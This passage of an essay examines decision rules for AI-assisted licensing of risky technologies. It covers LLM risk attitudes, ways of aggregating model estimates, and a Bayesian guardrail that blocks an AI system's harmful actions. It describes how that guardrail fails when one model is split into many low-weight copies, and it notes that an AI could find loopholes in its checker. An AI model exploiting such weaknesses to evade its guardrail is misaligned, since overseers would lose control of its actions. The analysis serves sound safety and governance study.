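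In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool that measures how strongly an AI bill emphasises five goals, such as national security and civil rights. They deliberately avoid judging whether a policy is worthwhile. They built the tool partly because policymakers already ask commercial language models to score bills, and the answers vary with the prompt and the model.

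Squiggle AI is the only one of these tools that readily accepts questions about catastrophes, and only because it accepts almost any question. Its makers don't describe any special treatment of disputed small probabilities or any comparison of decision rules. The cyber-risk models by Murray and colleagues estimate large losses but don't produce recommendations.

### How language models choose when the odds are unknown

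If a developer asked a language model for a verdict without specifying a decision rule, the result would depend on how the model handles risk and ambiguity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several models, most of them small, and looked most closely at Qwen3-4B. When this model was given the odds and reasoned before answering, its choices almost exactly matched those that maximize expected value. When it had to choose between a 50% chance of a prize and an unknown chance of the same prize, it strongly favored the known odds.

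The model's choice between the two bets doesn't show how averse to ambiguity it would be in a real decision. The bets had equal expected values if the unknown odds were taken as even, so any dislike of ambiguity, however slight, was enough to decide between them. The degree of aversion matters because, in the earlier smooth ambiguity calculation, the licence passed when θ was 0.004 and failed when it was 0.01. To estimate a model's θ, an experimenter would have to offer better and better prizes on the unknown bet.

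The choices were also easy to shift. Qwen3-4B never gambled when the prompt told it to feel even mild fear, and it gambled more when told to feel anger, including when the sure sum was worth more than the gamble. Tak and colleagues also induced emotions by altering the model's internal activity, which had smaller and less reliable effects. Sadness made the model more averse to ambiguity under one method and less averse under the other.

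Models also differ in how heavily they weigh losses. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated this weight for seven models by giving them a series of lotteries. A value of 1 means that a loss counts as much as a gain of the same size, and the human benchmark was 2.63. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.5 and GPT-5-Mini scored 4.0, while two smaller models scored at the bottom of the scale, as if losses hardly mattered. These numbers are rough, because the theory described some models' choices poorly and the researchers told the two reasoning models not to calculate expected values. Still, a developer who replaced one model with another could change the recommendation without changing the data.

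Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", which made the models' choices less consistent. Such phrases are a particular problem for small probabilities. In earlier research they cite, people took "very unlikely" to mean about 10%. If a safety report describes a 0.01% risk as "very unlikely" and a program converts the phrase to 10%, the expected net benefit of the licence falls from +$9.9bn to −$90bn.

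An older comparison found similar variety. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 against 360 people. In one game, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet points on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People bet little when the colours were nearly balanced and much more when one colour dominated. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%.

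These experiments used games with modest prizes, so they are weak evidence of how the newest models would treat a catastrophe. But they are a good reason to have a language model collect estimates and summarise the arguments for them, and to have ordinary code apply a written rule. The code will at least give the same result whenever it gets the same numbers.

### Rules that nobody chose

A developer can write a rule into ordinary code without realizing it. Each row of the table describes a reasonable-looking line from a program that uses the five models in the licence example, weighted equally where weights are needed.

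| What the program does | Result for the licence ($bn) | Verdict | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the median estimate | +9 | license | ignores how high the highest estimates are |
| Enters the average estimate | −12.2 | refuse | lets one model supply most of the risk |
| Enters the highest estimate "to be safe" | −90 | refuse | applies maximin |
| Simulates many futures and reports the median result | +10 | license | ignores any catastrophe less likely than not |
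| Simulates many futures, cuts off losses at $400bn and reports the mean | +1.1 | license | applies expected value with a cap |

The last two programs could run the same simulation. About 2.2% of the simulated futures contain a catastrophe, so the median result is always the full $10bn gain. The mean includes the catastrophes, but any cut-off below $450bn makes the licence pass. A developer might have added the cut-off only to stop extreme values from spoiling a chart.

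The choice of sources can have a similar effect. For nine in ten of the language models in Kauk's survey, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe was between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. If the licence were for an AI system and this were the catastrophe in question, nearly all the models' estimates would support refusal at the 1% break-even probability. If the possible loss were only $40bn, the break-even probability would be 25%, and nearly all the models' estimates would support granting the licence. Researchers would be split in both cases, since many answer below 1% and about a quarter answered 25% or more in the latest wave of their survey.

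For a benefit of $10bn, the language models disagree seriously only when the loss is between about $63bn and $286bn. Outside that range, a program that relied only on these models would report a consensus. Their errors are probably correlated, so their agreement adds little information beyond a single model's answer.

### Whose attitude to risk should apply?

Once a developer decides to make the rule explicit, someone has to choose how cautious it should be. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the underlying difficulty the *moral proxy problem*. An automated system acts on behalf of people, but it is often unclear whether those people are its individual users or the designers, regulators and others who control many copies of it at once.

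One of her examples is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. The second accident has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives against 1, but many people would choose the first, and that choice seems neither irrational nor immoral. A system that acts for the local coordinator should arguably respect that caution.

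Now suppose a designer has to set the policy for 100 such emergencies. The cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has a chance well below 1% of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, the cautious policy looks unreasonable. Developers usually build systems to maximise the expected value of some objective, so Thoma concludes that they have tacitly adopted the designer's perspective.

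There are also good arguments for the user's side. Reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, and a company or government that imposes one attitude on everyone overrides decisions that people used to make for themselves. Developers could let users adjust the setting. If they don't know what a user would want, they could apply the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. But they would have to accept a policy that almost certainly saves fewer people overall. Thoma also doesn't think everyone can simply share responsibility, because users can fairly object to answering for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases, and designers can object to answering for the total effect of users' caution.

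Her argument for the designer's side assumes known probabilities and independent risks. Neither assumption holds when one program applies the same disputed models to every case. Suppose the program advises on 10,000 small licences, each with a benefit of $1m and a possible loss of $100m. With the weights from the earlier ambiguity example, which give 5% weight to the model with a 10% probability of loss, the average probability of loss is 0.76%.

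If that figure were a known and independent risk for every licence, there would be about 76 losses, costing $7.6bn against benefits of $10bn. The chance of more than 100 losses, at which point costs would exceed benefits, is below 1%. But if one of the five models is right about all the licences, there is a 5% chance that it is the 10% model. In that case there would be about 1,000 losses and a net cost of $90bn. Adding more licences makes a net cost less likely if the risks are known and independent, but it doesn't change the 5% chance that the 10% model is right.

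This reverses part of the moral proxy problem. An individual user sees a small chance of losing $100m, while the designer sees a 5% chance that every user has followed the same bad advice. Under the smooth ambiguity rule with θ at 0.01 per billion dollars, each small licence passes on its own because the stakes are tiny, but all 10,000 fail when assessed together. Designers therefore have a reason to be less cautious than their users about independent risks and more cautious about errors in a shared model.

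Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes between treating a system as its user's proxy and treating it as an off-the-shelf tool. A user buying a tool could perhaps choose among several with published attitudes to risk. But that choice would leave out third parties. When a regulator licenses a dangerous technology, the people who might die are mostly neither users nor designers of the system, so neither group's attitude to risk is obviously the right one.

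### A guardrail based on plausible hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want a safety check that does not depend on anybody's taste. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a *guardrail*, a program that examines each action an AI system is about to take and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. Because the true probability is unknown, they calculate an upper limit from the hypotheses that remain plausible given the data.

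The program starts with a prior weight for each hypothesis and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the hypotheses from the most to the least probable and keeps hypothesis *i* if

weight of *i* ≥ α × (weight of *i* + weights of all hypotheses ranked above it)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α of α-maxmin. A low α keeps more hypotheses. The limit is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that remains:

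true probability of harm ≤ maximum of P(harm | *i*) over the hypotheses kept

This holds at every point in time with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the designer will accept. The guarantee has conditions:

- The true hypothesis is on the list and has a prior weight above zero.
- α is smaller than δ times that prior weight.
- The program calculates the updated weights correctly.

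The proof works because the true hypothesis produced the data, so the data rarely make it look very unlikely. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. A hypothesis that has fallen further is therefore probably false, and the program can drop it. The proof doesn't require independent data. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler result that uses the single hypothesis with the highest product of weight and probability of harm, but it holds only after an unknown amount of data.

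Suppose the regulator applies this to the licence with the same weights as before and accepts a δ of 10%. The model that puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% has a weight of 5%, so α must be below 0.5% to cover the case where that model is true. She sets α at 0.4%, which keeps all five models on the list and makes the upper limit 10%. She blocks anything whose upper limit exceeds the 1% break-even probability, so she refuses the licence, even though the weighted average of the models is only 0.76%.

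With this threshold, the guardrail is maximin expected utility applied to a set of models that evidence can shrink. If each model's probability applied independently to every similar technology, the program would drop the 10% model after 26 of them had come into use safely. The limit would then be 1%, just low enough to pass. This is an improvement on ordinary maximin, in which a model stays until somebody decides to remove it. For a catastrophe with no precedents, however, the guardrail depends entirely on the regulator's prior.

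Bengio and colleagues measured how much reward this caution gives up in a simulated game. A player repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very low α blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the hypotheses.

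A limit on the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks accumulate over many actions. The researchers list other unsolved problems, including how to define harm, how to calculate the weights for realistic hypotheses, and how to stop an AI system from finding loopholes in the program that checks it.

### Passing the case to a person

When the guardrail in the game blocked every option, the game stopped. A regulator can't stop in the same way, because refusing a licence also has drawbacks. A program could instead *abstain*, giving no verdict and passing the case to a person.

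The program could use the break-even test to decide when to abstain, giving a verdict only if the break-even probability is outside the range of the estimates. With a possible loss of $1,000bn and the five models, it would abstain on every licence worth between $10m and $100bn, which could be almost every case. Dropping implausible models first would reduce the number of abstentions. Once 26 safe cases had removed the 10% model, the program could approve any licence worth more than $10bn by itself.

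Abstention is worth the delay only if the person reviewing the case can add information. The regulator could check how the 10% model reached its figure, whether two models rely on the same report, or whether monitoring would reduce the danger, while a fixed program might check none of these. Under equal weights, knowing for certain which model is right was worth about $5.8bn to her, but a reviewer who only looks at the same five numbers adds none of that value.

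The reviewer may also approve whatever the software suggests. Ascher reports that staff at the Department of Transportation fear their job would become proofreading a machine's output, and argues that US agencies may be breaking the law if they rubber-stamp what a language model writes. Nobody has tested that argument in court. Hiding the software's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own might reduce rubber-stamping, but it would take more of her time.

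While a case waits for a decision, a default outcome applies. If the technology can't be used without a licence, abstaining has the same immediate effect as refusing. If the technology is already in use, abstaining lets that use continue. The developer has to choose this default, and at a slow-moving agency it could matter more than the decision rule.

### What the program should report

The program should show readers what its result depends on, whether it gives a verdict or abstains. The smallest useful report has five parts, shown in the table for the licence with equal weights.

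| Item | Entry for the licence |
|---|---|
| Range of estimates | 0.001% to 10%, from five models |
| Break-even probability | 1% ($10bn benefit, $1,000bn loss) |
| Verdict under each rule | License: median, geometric mean of odds. Refuse: arithmetic mean, minimax regret, maximin |
| Models that change a verdict | Without the 10% model, the arithmetic mean and minimax regret favour the licence and maximin is indifferent. Removing any other single model changes nothing |
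| Who chose the rule | Arithmetic mean, the supplier's default, which the agency did not change |

The reader can use the range and the break-even probability to check whether the choice of rule can change the verdict. If it can, the list of verdicts shows how, and the fourth row identifies which model to investigate. Each estimate also needs a note of the event, period and policy it refers to, and of any sources it shares with the others. A range of losses needs its cap stated, and a penalty for disagreement needs its θ and the unit of money.

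The last row addresses a dispute about responsibility. An expert quoted by Kommersant says Russia will have to decide whether the ministry or the drafting agency answers for the accuracy of automated cost estimates. If the report records that the supplier set the rule and the agency kept it, neither can later claim that the software decided. Carvão and colleagues argue more broadly that every policy analysis involves value judgments, and that readers should be able to see and contest them.

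A longer report also has a drawback, because an official who sees five verdicts can pick the rule that supports what she already wanted. An agency can guard against this by choosing its main rule before the estimates come in and printing the other verdicts for comparison. Readers can then see when the result depends on the choice of rule, and the official cannot quietly switch rules to get the result she wants.

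### Adding and removing models

People with a stake in the verdict can also change the list of models. Removing the 10% model is the simplest way to get the licence approved under the arithmetic mean or minimax regret. An applicant might argue that the model is outdated or outside the scope of the review, and might be right. Adding models is less conspicuous, and it changes the verdict more easily under some rules than others.

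| Rule | Verdict with five models | Additions that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | refuse | seven models at 0.001% |
| Median | license | three models at 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | license | five models at 10%, or one at about 99.9% |
| Minimax regret | refuse | none |
| Maximin | refuse | none |

At Squiggle AI's prices, an applicant could generate seven extra models for about $2.50. Minimax regret and maximin resist these additions, but someone opposed to a licence could block it under either rule by adding one alarming model. No rule in the table resists both kinds of manipulation.

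The guardrail can itself fail when one model is split into many similar ones. Suppose someone replaces the 10% model with 20 slightly different versions that each give the same 10% probability, and divides its 5% weight equally among them, so that each has a weight of 0.25%. With α at 0.4%, the program drops all 20, and the upper limit falls to 1%. The guarantee no longer holds, because α would have to be below 0.025% to cover such small prior weights, but a program with a fixed α would not detect this.

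Grouping models by origin before weighting them prevents the easiest ways to manipulate the result. Seven models from one laboratory, or 20 versions of one argument, would then share a single weight. Someone has to decide what counts as a common origin, which is especially hard for language models. An agency could also fix its criteria for admitting models before it sees their estimates, and publish a reason for every addition or removal.

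Applicants could also manipulate the estimate without involving the list, because the wording of their documents may affect a language model that reads them. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, since Tak and colleagues changed choices with explicit instructions about emotion, which are cruder than a persuasive safety report. Having the language model extract figures and evidence separately from the applicant's prose would reduce the risk.

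Publishing the tool and its method helps both honest critics and manipulators. A Russian business association wants companies to have access to the ministry's tool and method so that they can find errors and propose alternatives, according to Kommersant. A company with that access could also work out which model to attack or how many models to add. Secrecy would be a poor defence, because large applicants could probably infer the rule from past decisions while smaller critics could not. If the method is public and the report lists the models that change the verdict, opponents of the licence can see that its approval depends on leaving out the 10% model and ask why it is missing.
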